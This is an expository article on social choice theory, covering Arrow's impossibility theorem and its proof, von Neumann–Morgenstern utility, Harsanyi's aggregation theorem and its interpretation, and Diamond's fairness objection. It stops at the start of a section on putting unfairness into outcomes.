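# Aggregating extended preferences over persons, uncertain outcomes and time

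## What is being combined, and Arrow's theorem

Social choice theory is the study of how to combine the preferences of a group's members into one ranking for the group. In the classic version, people rank plain outcomes, such as candidates for an office or ways of dividing a budget. But people also have preferences between gambles, between plans with benefits spread over decades, and between being one person and being another. Since the middle of the twentieth century, economists and philosophers have worked on how to combine these richer preferences, and on the problems that arise when people disagree about probabilities, how much the future counts or whose life is better. Much of that work starts from a theorem about plain outcomes, which the American economist Kenneth Arrow proved as a graduate student and published in 1950.

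### Orderings, profiles and a voting cycle

Someone prefers x to y when she ranks x above y, for whatever reason. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, Arrow let each person rank states of society by any standard, such as her own relative income or how equal incomes are. He assumed only that each person's preferences form an ordering, meaning a ranking that is reflexive (every option is at least as good as itself), complete (she can compare any two options, with ties allowed) and transitive (if x equals or beats y, and y equals or beats z, then x equals or beats z).

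Completeness is open to dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* doubts that a reasonable person must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty. Transitivity has a stronger defence. Someone who prefers A to C, but finds B at least as good as A and C at least as good as B, should be willing to swap A for B, swap B for C, and then pay to get A back. She would then have what she started with, but less money.

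A profile is a list of each person's preferences. An aggregation rule is a function that takes a profile and returns one social relation. "Society prefers x to y" means that the rule places x above y, and doesn't imply that society has a mind. The rule can be written as a table with one row per profile. Three options can be ordered in 13 ways, counting ties, so the table for three people has 13³ = 2,197 rows.

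Majority voting, the obvious way to fill in the table, quickly fails. Suppose three siblings inherit a house, which they can sell, rent out or keep for family holidays.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | sell | rent | keep |
| Ben | rent | keep | sell |
| Cleo | keep | sell | rent |

Ana and Cleo prefer selling to renting, so selling wins that vote two to one. Ana and Ben prefer renting to keeping, so renting wins that one. But Ben and Cleo prefer keeping to selling, so keeping beats selling. The majority preference is therefore circular, although each sibling's own ranking is consistent. If they vote in two rounds, the order of the votes determines the outcome. The family keeps the house if the first vote is between selling and renting, and sells it if the first vote is between renting and keeping.

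The Marquis de Condorcet published this paradox in 1785. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, cycles become probable in large electorates if every profile is equally likely, but even small systematic departures from that assumption can make them much rarer.

### Arrow's conditions

Condorcet and his contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda studied particular voting methods. Arrow instead wrote down properties that an acceptable rule ought to have, and asked which rules have them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives the five conditions in what is now their standard form:

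- Unrestricted domain: the rule returns a result for every logically possible profile of orderings.
- Social ordering: the result is always an ordering, never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers x to y, society ranks x strictly above y.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA): the social ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no dictator, that is, no person whose strict preferences settle the social ranking whatever others prefer.

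Arrow's theorem is that, with three or more options and a finite number of people, no aggregation rule meets all five.

If we drop any one of Arrow's five conditions, some rule meets the other four. Majority voting fails only social ordering. A rule that always returns the same fixed ranking fails only weak Pareto, and one that lets Ana decide everything fails only non-dictatorship. To relax the domain condition, suppose the options line up from left to right, as tax rates do, and each person likes an option less the further it lies from her favourite. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting never cycles when preferences have this shape and the number of voters is odd.

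Weakening social ordering without dropping it helps very little. Allan Gibbard examined rules under which strict social preferences are transitive but ties need not be. He found that every such rule satisfying unrestricted domain, weak Pareto and IIA has a set of oligarchs. If they all strictly prefer one option to another, society ranks it strictly higher. Each oligarch also has a veto, meaning that society cannot rank an option strictly above one she strictly prefers to it.

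IIA is the hardest condition to understand, and Borda's method illustrates what it excludes. Suppose four options earn 4, 3, 2 and 1 points for first to last place on each ballot. One voter ranks them A, B, C, D and two voters rank them B, A, C, D. B wins with 11 points to A's 10. If the first voter now moves B to the bottom of her list, B drops to 9 points and A wins. IIA forbids that switch, because nobody has changed her mind about A against B. It also removes an incentive to cheat, since under Borda's method a voter who favours A could move B down on purpose.

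Arrow defended IIA with the case of a candidate who dies after the votes are in. He argued that we should cross out the dead candidate's name and count the remaining preferences as they stand. But a death changes which options are available without changing anyone's preferences, whereas IIA compares two profiles in which preferences differ. The political theorist Gerry Mackie also objects that in the American presidential election of 2000, IIA would make voters' opinions of Ralph Nader irrelevant to the ranking of Al Gore and George W. Bush, though Nader was on the ballot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it surprising how little anyone has said to justify the condition over the decades, and it looks like the least secure of the five.

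"Dictator" is also a technical term. A person is a dictator if society shares all her strict preferences, whether or not this is because she has power. The same encyclopedia entry gives the example of Zelig, a member of a committee of three who always adopts the preferences of whoever sits next to him. He is never in the minority, so he counts as a dictator under majority voting. This result depends on restricting the profiles to those in which he agrees with his neighbor. With an unrestricted domain, a dictator prevails even in profiles where everyone else disagrees with her, which is much closer to the ordinary meaning of the word.

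### How the proof works

The usual proof tracks which groups are decisive. A group is decisive over x against y if society ranks x above y whenever all the group's members do, whatever outsiders prefer. Weak Pareto makes the whole population decisive over every pair. Two further steps, which the economist Cato identifies in most proofs as "field expansion" and "group contraction", then show that a single person is decisive over every pair, and is therefore a dictator.

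Field expansion extends a group's power over one pair of options to every pair. Suppose society ranks x above y when every member of a group does and every outsider prefers y to x. Take any third option z. Let the members rank x first, y second and z third, and let the outsiders rank y above both x and z, but rank x and z against each other in any way. Society ranks x above y because the group does, and y above z by weak Pareto, since everyone does. By transitivity, it ranks x above z. By IIA, society's ranking of x and z can depend only on how people rank those two, and the outsiders could have ranked them in any way. So the group is decisive over x against z. A mirror-image argument shows that it is decisive over z against y, and repeating the two arguments shows that it is decisive over every pair.

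In group contraction, we take a decisive group with at least two members, split it in two, and give the resulting blocs the same pattern of rankings as the three siblings.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| One part of the group | x | y | z |
| Other part of the group | y | z | x |
| Everyone else | z | x | y |

The whole decisive group ranks y above z, so society does too. If society also ranks x above z, it agrees with only the first part of the group, since everyone else prefers z to x. IIA carries that result to every profile with the same split over x and z, and field expansion then makes the first part decisive over all pairs. If society does not rank x above z, it ranks z at least as high as x, and since it ranks y above z, it must rank y above x. Only the second part prefers y to x, so by the same reasoning the second part is decisive over all pairs. Either way a smaller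 group is decisive, and repeating the step eventually leaves a single decisive person.

The last step needs a finite population. With infinitely many people, the conditions need not produce an individual dictator, as Bonifacio (2026) points out in *Dictatorial profiles*. Bonifacio also gives a new proof for strict preferences that works one profile at a time.

D'Antoni (2024), in *From Condorcet's paradox to Arrow*, gives a different proof that shows by counting how restrictive the conditions are. With three people, three options and no ties, there are more than 10¹⁶⁸ ways to assign a social ordering to every profile. IIA and weak Pareto leave eight candidates. Three are dictatorships. The other five are majority rule, a "minority rule" that adopts the smaller group's preference, and three rules that reverse one chosen person's preferences except where everybody agrees. Each of these five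 produces a cycle on some profile. For example, suppose the rule reverses person 1's preferences, and the three people rank the options z, y, x; y, z, x; and z, x, y. Society must put x above y and y above z to reverse person 1's preferences, and must put z above x because all three people do. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (2025) extends the method to rankings with ties.

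Scholars disagree about what the theorem means for democracy. The political scientist William Riker took it to show that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea. Amartya Sen, the economist who did most to extend Arrow's framework, drew the narrower lesson that rankings alone carry too little information for a satisfactory social judgement. Sen's reading fits the proof better, because at every step the rule may use only who prefers which of two options, so it makes no difference whether one person cares a great deal and another hardly at all.

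### Richer things to rank

The options in Arrow's framework can be anything people can rank. They become richer than plain outcomes when they include uncertainty, time or the identity of the person.

A prospect is an option whose result is uncertain, and it can be a lottery or an act. A lottery has probabilities that everyone agrees on, as when the siblings toss a fair coin to decide who gets the house. An act assigns an outcome to each state of the world and leaves the probabilities to each person's judgement. Keeping the house in the hope that a railway station opens nearby is an act, since Ana may think the station 80% likely and Ben only 20%. The distinction follows two readings of probability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern treated probabilities as objective chances, while Frank Ramsey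 and Leonard Savage treated them as degrees of belief. Someone who ranks acts by expected utility, using her own probabilities, maximises subjective expected utility. John Harsanyi's theorem, the main positive result in the field, concerns lotteries. Much of the later difficulty comes from disagreement about acts.

A stream is a sequence of outcomes, one for each period. Selling the house brings a large sum this year and nothing afterwards, while renting it out brings a smaller sum every year. Two siblings with the same tastes and beliefs can still rank these streams differently if one discounts later years more heavily.

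An extended alternative pairs a possible world with a person, and represents being that person in that world. Suppose Ben would lose his only home if the siblings sold, and Ana would lose a place to spend August. Cleo might judge that being Ben in the world where they sell is worse than being Ana in that world. Her judgement is an extended preference. It differs in kind from Cleo's own ranking of selling and keeping because it compares positions in life, including positions that are not hers.

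### Utility from lotteries

Lotteries make it possible to measure the relative sizes of the gaps between options, which a ranking leaves out. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a traveller likes Cardiff best, Bangkok second and Amsterdam least. Any three numbers in the right order represent that ranking, so they don't show whether Bangkok is nearly as good as Cardiff or barely better than Amsterdam. Averages of such numbers are useless as well. An even chance of options labelled 2 and 4 averages 3, which is higher than the 2.5 from an even chance of options labelled 0 and 5. Relabelling the top option 10 instead of 5 preserves the order but raises the second gamble's average to 5, so the second gamble now comes out ahead.

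The remedy is to offer the traveller a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between her best and worst options, and to adjust the chances until she is indifferent. Suppose she is indifferent when the lottery gives a ¾ chance of Cardiff and a ¼ chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1, then Bangkok has the same utility as the lottery, which is ¼ × 0 + ¾ × 1 = ¾. For a traveller who is indifferent when the chance of Cardiff is 95%, Bangkok has a utility of 0.95.

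Numbers of this kind are called von Neumann–Morgenstern (vNM) utilities, and their expected value represents a person's ranking of lotteries. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person has such numbers if her preferences over lotteries are complete and transitive and satisfy continuity and independence. Continuity means roughly that, for any three options in descending order, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. The calibration relies on this condition. Independence means that if she prefers one lottery to another, she still prefers it when both are mixed in the same proportion with the same third lottery. This condition concerns how one person ranks lotteries and is unrelated to IIA, which concerns how a rule responds to many people's preferences.

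The choice of 0 and 1 for the endpoints was arbitrary. If Amsterdam is at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok has to be at 4, three quarters of the way up. The formula u′ = 4u + 1 converts the old numbers to the new ones, which rank every lottery exactly as before. In general, u and au + b describe the same preferences for any positive a and any b. The zero point and the size of the unit are conventions, much as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit. Ratios of differences don't depend on the scale, so the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff on both. But it makes no sense to call Cardiff "five times as good" as Amsterdam, because that ratio holds only on the new scale and is undefined on the old one, where Amsterdam is at 0.

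### Comparing one person with another

vNM utilities do not by themselves allow comparisons between people, because each person's scale has its own arbitrary zero and unit. Two travellers might both be indifferent between Bangkok and that same ¾ lottery, and so have identical preferences over these lotteries, even if the three cities range from terrible to wonderful for one and from bad to quite bad for the other.

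Welfare comparisons between people are of two kinds. Let Wᵢ(x) be how well off person i is in x. A level comparison concerns who is better off than whom, and has the form Wᵢ(x) ≥ Wⱼ(y). A unit comparison concerns whose gain or loss is larger, and sets the ratio of i's change in welfare to j's. Suppose selling the house rather than keeping it takes Ana from 0 to 2 and Ben from 1 to 0. Selling then has the higher total, 2 to 1. Tripling Ben's numbers changes none of his preferences, even over lotteries, but it gives keeping the higher total, 3 to 2. Adding 10 to each of Ben's original numbers also leaves his preferences unchanged, but it reverses a level comparison, because he is then better off than Ana after a sale instead of worse off.

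Comparing welfare between people requires a limit on how far their scales can vary independently, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. Level comparisons are meaningful if any transformation of the numbers has to be the same for everyone. Unit comparisons are meaningful if everyone shares the same unit, even if each person's zero point can be set separately. Arrow's framework imposes neither limit. His profiles contain only orderings, so any two sets of welfare numbers that produce the same orderings must lead to the same social ranking.

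Arrow deliberately left out comparisons between people, because he held that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning", a view he adopted from the neoclassical economics of his day. Even if people's preferences differ in strength, he saw no sense in adding a magnitude in one mind to a magnitude in another. This restriction is reasonable for elections, since a ballot can record a ranking but can hardly establish who is more disappointed. Sen argued that it is much harder to defend when a planner is judging which state of society is better.

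Two cases in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy show what Arrow's framework leaves out. In both, a policy moves money from Peter to Paul, so Paul favours it and Peter opposes it. In the first case Peter is rich and Paul is poor, and in the second their fortunes are reversed. IIA alone would let a rule approve the first transfer and reject the second, because the two cases involve different pairs of options. But D'Antoni proves that, for strict preferences, IIA and weak Pareto together force an Arrovian rule to treat any two pairs alike whenever the pattern of preferences is the same. The rule must therefore approve both transfers or neither. The cases differ in who is worse off beforehand. Before the first transfer, being Paul is worse than being Peter. Arrow's profiles cannot represent this level comparison, because it ranks two extended alternatives.

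## When everyone agrees on the probabilities: Harsanyi's theorem

Arrow's profiles leave out how much each person stands to gain or lose. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, used lotteries to bring in some of this information. He assumed that society ranks lotteries as consistently as its members do and respects their unanimous judgements, and concluded that it must rank lotteries by a weighted sum of the members' vNM utilities. Utilitarians since Jeremy Bentham had added up people's happiness, but had given little argument for adding it rather than combining it in some other way. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, observe that John Stuart Mill, Henry Sidgwick and Richard Hare took adding for granted. They think Harsanyi's argument for it may well be the last century's most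 important work in ethical theory.

### The theorem

Take a finite group of people and all the lotteries over some set of outcomes. The theorem has three premises:

- Each person's ranking of the lotteries satisfies the vNM axioms (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence).
- Society's ranking of the same lotteries satisfies them too.
- If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society. Economists call this condition Pareto indifference.

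Now choose any vNM utility function for each person, u₁ to uₙ, and any vNM utility function W for society. There are then fixed numbers a₁ to aₙ and b such that, for every lottery,

W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b.

The constant b raises the value of every lottery equally, so only the weights a₁ to aₙ affect the ranking.

Unlike Arrow's theorem, Harsanyi's concerns a single profile. It has no counterpart to IIA and doesn't imply anything about how society's ranking would change if people's preferences changed. The "people" can be anything with a vNM ranking. Hänni (2023), in *Harsányi’s Utilitarian Theorem*, lists the member states of the European Union, one person's future selves and the rival moral theories that someone is unsure about, but warns that some of these uses are doubtful, since a moral theory built on strict duties may not have a vNM ranking.

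Pareto indifference is one of several ex ante Pareto principles, which concern agreement before the uncertainty resolves. Stronger versions restrict the weights more.

| How people compare lotteries p and q | What society must do | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone is indifferent | Be indifferent | Any sign |
| Everyone finds p at least as good | Find p at least as good | Can all be zero or more |
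| Everyone finds p at least as good, and someone strictly prefers it | Strictly prefer p | Can all be positive |

Strong Pareto combines the top and bottom rows. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, finds the same pattern of signs in a version of the theorem that covers many profiles at once. Another principle is that society strictly prefers p to q whenever everyone does. If everyone strictly ranks at least one pair of lotteries the same way, this principle gives weights of zero or more, with at least one above zero.

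Pareto indifference alone does not determine the signs of the weights on people's utilities. As Hänni points out, it permits a society that ranks lotteries by *minus* the sum of those utilities. Such a society is indifferent whenever all its members are, but when they all prefer one lottery to another, it has the opposite preference. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, Harsanyi used Pareto indifference in 1955 and suggested in a footnote adding a strong Pareto condition.

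### Why the utilities add up

Suppose Ana would like a painting from the inherited house, Ben would like the piano, and neither cares what the other gets. Compare two ways of using a coin. In the "together" toss, heads gives both siblings what they want and tails gives them nothing. In the "apart" toss, heads gives Ana the painting and Ben nothing, while tails gives Ben the piano and Ana nothing. Either way Ana has a half chance of the painting and Ben has a half chance of the piano, so both are indifferent between the tosses. By Pareto indifference, society is indifferent too. Since society ranks lotteries by expected utility,

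½W(both) + ½W(neither) = ½W(painting only) + ½W(piano only).

If we set society's zero at the outcome where neither sibling gets anything, then W(both) = W(painting only) + W(piano only). Gustafsson and Kowalczyk build their proof around a comparison of this kind. Anyone who cares about equal results may object here, because the together toss always leaves the siblings equal and the apart toss never does. That objection is part of the debate over fair chances and fair results.

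We can now show that each sibling's contribution is proportional to their own utility. Suppose Ana's utility is 0 for nothing and 1 for the painting, and she is indifferent between a lamp and a 60% chance of the painting. Her utility for the lamp is then 0.6. Ben gets nothing in either case, so he is also indifferent, and society must be indifferent too. Hence W(lamp only) = 0.6 × W(painting only). By the same reasoning, the value to society of anything else Ana might receive is her utility for it multiplied by W(painting only), which is her weight. Ben's weight is W(piano only). If the painting alone is worth 2 to society and the piano alone is worth 3, then W = 2u(Ana) + 3u(Ben).

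This argument assumes we can give one sibling something without affecting the other. Hänni gives a short proof that doesn't need this assumption, for any finite number of outcomes. Each person's utilities for the outcomes form a row of numbers, and so do society's. Suppose society's row is not a weighted sum of the people's rows plus a constant. Then, by linear algebra, we can start from the lottery that makes every outcome equally likely and shift a little probability between outcomes so that society's expected utility rises while each person's stays the same. Everyone would be indifferent to the shift, but society would prefer it, which contradicts Pareto indifference.

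### A planner who protects the worse-off

The theorem rules out some attractive ways of caring about inequality. Suppose there are three outcomes, with these vNM utilities for Ana and Ben:

| | Ana | Ben | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| y | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| z | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Coin flip between x and y | 0.5 expected | 0.5 expected | 0 expected |

Both siblings prefer the coin flip to z, since 0.5 is more than 0.4. But a planner who maximises the expected value of the lower utility picks z, because the flip always leaves one of them with 0. She violates one premise, the Pareto principle, but satisfies all the vNM axioms, since she attaches a number to each outcome and maximises its expected value.

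With only these three outcomes, she violates only the stronger versions of the Pareto condition. No two different lotteries over x, y and z leave both siblings indifferent, so Pareto indifference never applies. Her values also fit the formula, since they equal 2 − 2u(Ana) − 2u(Ben), though the weights are negative. If we add an outcome that gives both siblings 0 and that she also values at 0, she violates Pareto indifference as well. A lottery with a 40% chance of x, a 40% chance of y and a 20% chance of the new outcome has an expected utility of 0.4 for each sibling. Both siblings are therefore indifferent between this lottery and z, but she values the lottery at 0 and z at 0.4.

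A less extreme planner has the same problem. If she adds the square roots of the siblings' utilities, which gives extra weight to whoever has less, the coin flip scores 1 and z scores about 1.26.

The planner could instead calculate each sibling's expected utility first and then rank the options by the lower of the two. She would choose the coin flip, which scores 0.5 against the alternative's 0.4, and so agree with Ana and Ben. But she would violate independence. She is indifferent between x and y, which both score 0, so by independence she should rate a coin flip between them as exactly as good as x, yet she rates it higher.

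Gonzalez and Pnevmatikos (2023), in *A Story of Consistency*, trace the whole difference between adding utilities and protecting the worst-off to cases like this. They study rules that choose options from a table of utilities, and show that the two approaches share four basic conditions, including equal treatment of people. The two approaches differ on a consistency condition, which the sum rule satisfies and the worst-off rule violates. If a coin toss will decide which of two tables applies, and a rule chooses the same option under both, it should also choose that option before the toss. With the siblings' numbers, the worst-off rule selects z after the toss, whether the alternative is x or y, but when applied to expected utilities before the toss, it selects the gamble over z.

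### What the weights mean

The weights depend on the arbitrary units in which we measure each person's utility. If W = 2u(Ana) + 3u(Ben), we can triple Ben's utilities without changing his preferences, and his weight drops to 1. If we also double Ana's, an unweighted sum represents the same social ranking of lotteries. We can make any set of positive weights all equal 1 by choosing the right units, so equal weights are no evidence that society treats people equally.

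The premises also allow many different social rankings. Giving Ana a weight of a million and Ben a weight of one satisfies all of them, including strong Pareto. If society only has to follow unanimous strict preferences, Ben's weight can be zero, which makes Ana a dictator in Arrow's sense.

Even when the social ranking and everyone's units are fixed, there may be more than one set of weights. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2016) state in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* that the weights are unique if and only if nobody's utility function is a weighted sum of the others' plus a constant. Suppose Cleo's utility always equals Ana's plus Ben's. Then u(Ana) + u(Ben) + u(Cleo) equals 3u(Ana) + 3u(Ben) − u(Cleo) for every lottery. A social ranking can therefore satisfy strong Pareto and still be represented with a negative weight for Cleo, which is why the table above has "can all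 be positive". In the siblings' original choice between selling, renting and keeping the house, the weights are never unique, because with three options at most two of the utility functions can be independent.

d’Aspremont and Mongin (2008), in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi’s Aggregation Theorem*, collect the repairs. The weights become unique if, for each person, there is a pair of lotteries between which she alone is not indifferent. They become equal if society is indifferent whenever people swap utility levels, so that 3 for Ana and 5 for Ben is exactly as good as 5 for Ana and 3 for Ben. This second repair is only as good as the numbers. Somebody has to put Ana and Ben on a common scale beforehand, which their vNM utilities alone cannot do.

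The philosopher John Broome reverses the order in his book *Weighing Goods*. As Nebel explains, Broome uses the theorem's conclusion as the basis for comparing benefits to different people. On his view, when we judge that a benefit to Ana counts for more than a benefit to Ben, we settle which benefit is larger. This works if we start from the correct ranking, but we can't use it to detect a biased one. If a planner gave Ben's interests a tiny weight out of prejudice, this method would imply that Ben's benefits were tiny.

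### Whether vNM utility measures well-being

Even if we solve the problem of units, Sen's objection remains. He argued that Harsanyi's sum might not be a sum of well-being, because vNM utilities represent a person's ranking of lotteries and need not measure how well her life goes. Suppose that well-being has its own scale, and that Ana and Ben are both cautious, so that each person's vNM utility is the square root of their well-being. One policy gives Ana a well-being of 100 and Ben 0, and another gives them 36 each. A classical utilitarian chooses the unequal policy, because its total well-being is 100 against 72. But the sum of vNM utilities is higher under the equal policy, at 12 against 10. Fleurbaey and Mongin quote Sen's conclusion that the theorem "does not yield utilitarianism as such – only linearity".

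The economist John Weymark added that even the linearity is a matter of convention. The vNM axioms constrain only how people rank lotteries, and they don't require us to represent that ranking with numbers whose expected value we maximise. If we replace each utility u with eᵘ, an equally weighted sum becomes a product, and society's ranking stays the same.

Harsanyi replied that if we choose policies by a weighted sum of vNM utilities but refuse to call those utilities welfare, we are still utilitarians, engaged in a "cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, thinks that he missed Sen's point, but that he had a good reason to. She cites Broome's doubt that we have a clear intuitive concept of *how much* better one thing is than another, even though we have concepts of better and worse. If we lack that concept, there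 may be no independent scale of welfare that vNM utility could fail to match.

Greaves compares "well-being" to the size of cube-shaped packages. Everyone knows what it means for one cube to be bigger than another, but "twice as big" could mean twice the side, twice the face area or twice the volume, and ordinary usage doesn't settle which. She thinks talk of well-being before the 1940s was probably indefinite in the same way. Harsanyi was therefore free to stipulate that differences in well-being are measured by differences in vNM utility, much as a physicist might stipulate that "mass" means rest mass. If his premises are correct, weighted utilitarianism is true when well-being is defined this way.

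A hedonist might instead fix the scale by counting the distinguishable levels of happiness between two states, or by measuring whatever in the brain makes people happy. Greaves considers these methods less faithful to ordinary talk, because a ranking of lotteries reflects how much each change matters for the person, while ten steps of happiness near the top of the scale might matter far less than ten near the bottom. She presents this conclusion as tentative, and she accepts that Sen and Weymark would be right if "well-being" definitely referred to some other scale. Her argument does answer the charge that Harsanyi simply confused two quantities. But it is unlikely to persuade a hedonist who has a workable count of happiness, because the totals on that count will still be 100 against 72 and the hedonist will have no reason to change scales.

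Fleurbaey and Mongin instead grant Sen an independent measure of well-being and try to prove that it coincides with vNM utility. They imagine a classical utilitarian who ranks riskless outcomes by total well-being, and assume that she can extend this ranking to lotteries in a way that satisfies the vNM axioms and Pareto indifference. Harsanyi's theorem then applies to her, so her ranking of riskless outcomes must also follow a weighted sum of people's vNM utilities. If outcomes vary continuously and people's well-being can vary independently, the two sums can give the same ranking only if each person's well-being is one of that person's vNM utility functions. Anyone else who accepts Harsanyi's premises must then rank outcomes by a weighted sum of well-being.

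The example of the cautious siblings shows how much depends on the assumption about lotteries. The utilitarian is indifferent between 100 for Ana with 0 for Ben and the reverse, so the siblings' vNM utilities would need equal weights. But equal weights rank 36 each above 100 and 0, while she prefers 100 and 0. So she cannot extend her ranking to lotteries in the way Fleurbaey and Mongin assume. Suppose, for example, that she ranks lotteries by expected total well-being. Ana is indifferent between a certain 25 and an even chance of 100 or 0, because both have an expected vNM utility of 5. If Ben is unaffected, Pareto indifference requires the utilitarian to be indifferent too, but she prefers the gamble, which has an expected total of 50.

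Fleurbaey and Mongin answer that they know of no utilitarian who would dismiss the two conditions as irrelevant, so critics have to argue against the conditions themselves. That seems fair, but a utilitarian can do so by holding that society should maximise well-being even when people are more cautious about their own well-being than she is on their behalf. Greaves, from the opposite side, objects that if "well-being" has no definite scale apart from vNM utility, this imagined utilitarian has no definite quantities to add up, and the extra symbols in the proof have no interpretation.

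### Weaker axioms

The theorem needs much less than the full vNM axioms. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2019), in *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness*, drop completeness and continuity. In their example, someone finds fame and love only roughly comparable. She prefers two units of either to one unit of the other, but cannot rank one unit of fame against one of love, which violates completeness. She also values money only as a tie-breaker, so no sum of it makes up for the smallest loss of fame or love. This violates continuity, because no mixture of a better and a worse option matches the middle one if one of the gaps between them is infinitely more important than the other.

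When a person cannot compare some options, a single number cannot represent her preferences, but a list of numbers can, together with a rule for when one list outranks another. McCarthy and colleagues prove that if the rankings of people and society can be represented this way, Pareto indifference still makes society's ranking a linear combination of the individual ones, even in an infinite population. If the population is finite and the stronger Pareto conditions also hold, society's ranking is again a sum. McCarthy and colleagues also add one condition for options that cannot be compared. In its simplest form, if one person cannot compare two options and everyone else is indifferent between them, society cannot compare them either.

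Their version of Harsanyi's theorem keeps independence, and without it society's ranking need not be a weighted sum of utilities. The planner who ranks options by the lower of the two *expected* utilities has a complete, transitive and continuous ranking, and she never goes against a unanimous strict preference, but no weighted sum matches her choices. Strong Pareto also carries individuals' violations of independence over to society. When a choice affects only Ana, society must rank the options as she does, so if she violates independence in such choices, society does too.

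Philippe Mongin and Marcus Pivato (2015), however, replaced independence with a condition that does not refer to expected utility. They described a prospect as a matrix, with a row for each person and a column for each state of the world. They required society's ranking to be separable by row and by column, so that a comparison between two versions of one row or column does not depend on what is in the others. They derived the additive form from this. Fleurbaey (2020), in *Philippe Mongin 1950–2020*, calls the result perhaps the strongest version of Harsanyi's theorem then available. The planner who compares expected utilities violates the condition for columns, because she wants x on heads if the coin brings y on tails, but y on heads if it brings x on tails.

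## Fair chances and fair results

A planner who cares about equality can try to equalise people's chances or their results. Suppose we write the siblings' utilities in a table, with a row for each person and a column for each way a lottery can turn out. In *ex ante* evaluation, we first work along the rows to find how good the lottery is for each person, usually by taking her expected utility, and then combine these values. In *ex post* evaluation, we first work down the columns to judge each final distribution, and then take the expected value of those judgements. Under Harsanyi's weighted sum the order makes no difference, because the sum of expected utilities equals the expected sum. Mongin and Pivato (2018) note that when everyone agrees on the probabilities, society can accept both approaches together. But if a planner prefers equal distributions to unequal ones with the same total,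 the order of the two steps can change her choice.

### Diamond's coin

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to the assumption that society should rank lotteries by expected utility. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, give a numerical example. A government has one indivisible good and two people with equal claims to it, say Ana and Ben. It can give the good to Ana, which yields utilities of 1 for her and 0 for Ben, or toss a fair coin to decide who gets it.

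Since the claims are equal, society is indifferent between Ana getting the good and Ben getting it. By independence, it must stay indifferent if we mix each outcome half and half with "Ana gets it". Mixing "Ana gets it" with itself changes nothing, and mixing "Ben gets it" with "Ana gets it" produces the coin toss. So society must be indifferent between giving Ana the good outright and tossing a coin for it. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives Ben a fair chance.

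This judgement doesn't conflict with any Pareto principle, since Ana would rather have the good outright and Ben would rather toss. It does conflict with Independence, and even with a weaker principle that Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, call State Dominance: one prospect is at least as good as another if its outcome is at least as good in every state of the world. Ana gets the good under both policies if the coin lands heads, and if it lands tails the toss gives it to Ben instead, which is equally good, so State Dominance implies that the two policies are equally good. Someone who agrees with Diamond therefore has to reject every theory of social choice that includes State Dominance, not only expected utility.

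People also have other reasons for drawing lots. In 1841 a seaman called Holmes helped to force passengers out of an overloaded longboat, and the judge at his trial held that the crew should have chosen the victims by lot, partly to guard against "partiality and oppression". This reason does not conflict with independence, because a lottery that prevents favouritism has better results. Diamond's objection succeeds only if the toss is better even when everyone knows the planner is impartial.

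### Harsanyi's replies

Harsanyi answered in 1975 that when we act for other people we should meet, if anything, "higher standards of rationality" than in our private affairs. Sen replied that he did not believe a higher standard meant satisfying the independence axiom. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) adds that a higher standard might mean more caution. Harsanyi's premises forbid this extra caution because they require society to take exactly the risks Ana would in a choice that affects only her.

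Harsanyi's more interesting reply was that people's circumstances already depend on chance. He asked why an official lottery should be fairer than the "great biological lottery produced by nature". If genetic engineers could shuffle everyone's genes at random, everyone would have an equal chance of getting the best ones, but few people would think this fairer than leaving the genes where they are.

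Critics also argued that a planner who values the toss would never stop tossing. Once the coin has landed heads, she must again choose between giving Ana the good and tossing for it, and by Diamond's reasoning she should toss.

Epstein and Segal reply that the siblings' claims are no longer equal after the first toss. If we keep counting the chance that Ben had on tails, a second toss after heads would leave Ana with one chance in four overall and Ben with three in four. They treat nature's lottery the same way, arguing that, viewed from before birth, everyone had a chance of the best genes, so a second draw adds nothing. This explains why the tossing need not go on forever, but it is less convincing about genes. The model does not settle when we should start counting, as Epstein and Segal acknowledge, so we cannot use it to decide whether a draw that nobody organised satisfied anyone's claim.

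They also show what could replace Harsanyi's sum. They give up independence and require instead that, when society is indifferent between two lotteries but some people disagree about them, an even mixture of the two is better than any other mixture. With strong Pareto and continuity, this makes social welfare a quadratic function of people's expected utilities. One example for two people is

W = ½(u₁² + u₂²) + 2u₁u₂.

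 Giving Ana the good outright scores 0.5. The toss gives each sibling an expected utility of ½ and scores 0.75.

### Putting the unfairness into the outcome

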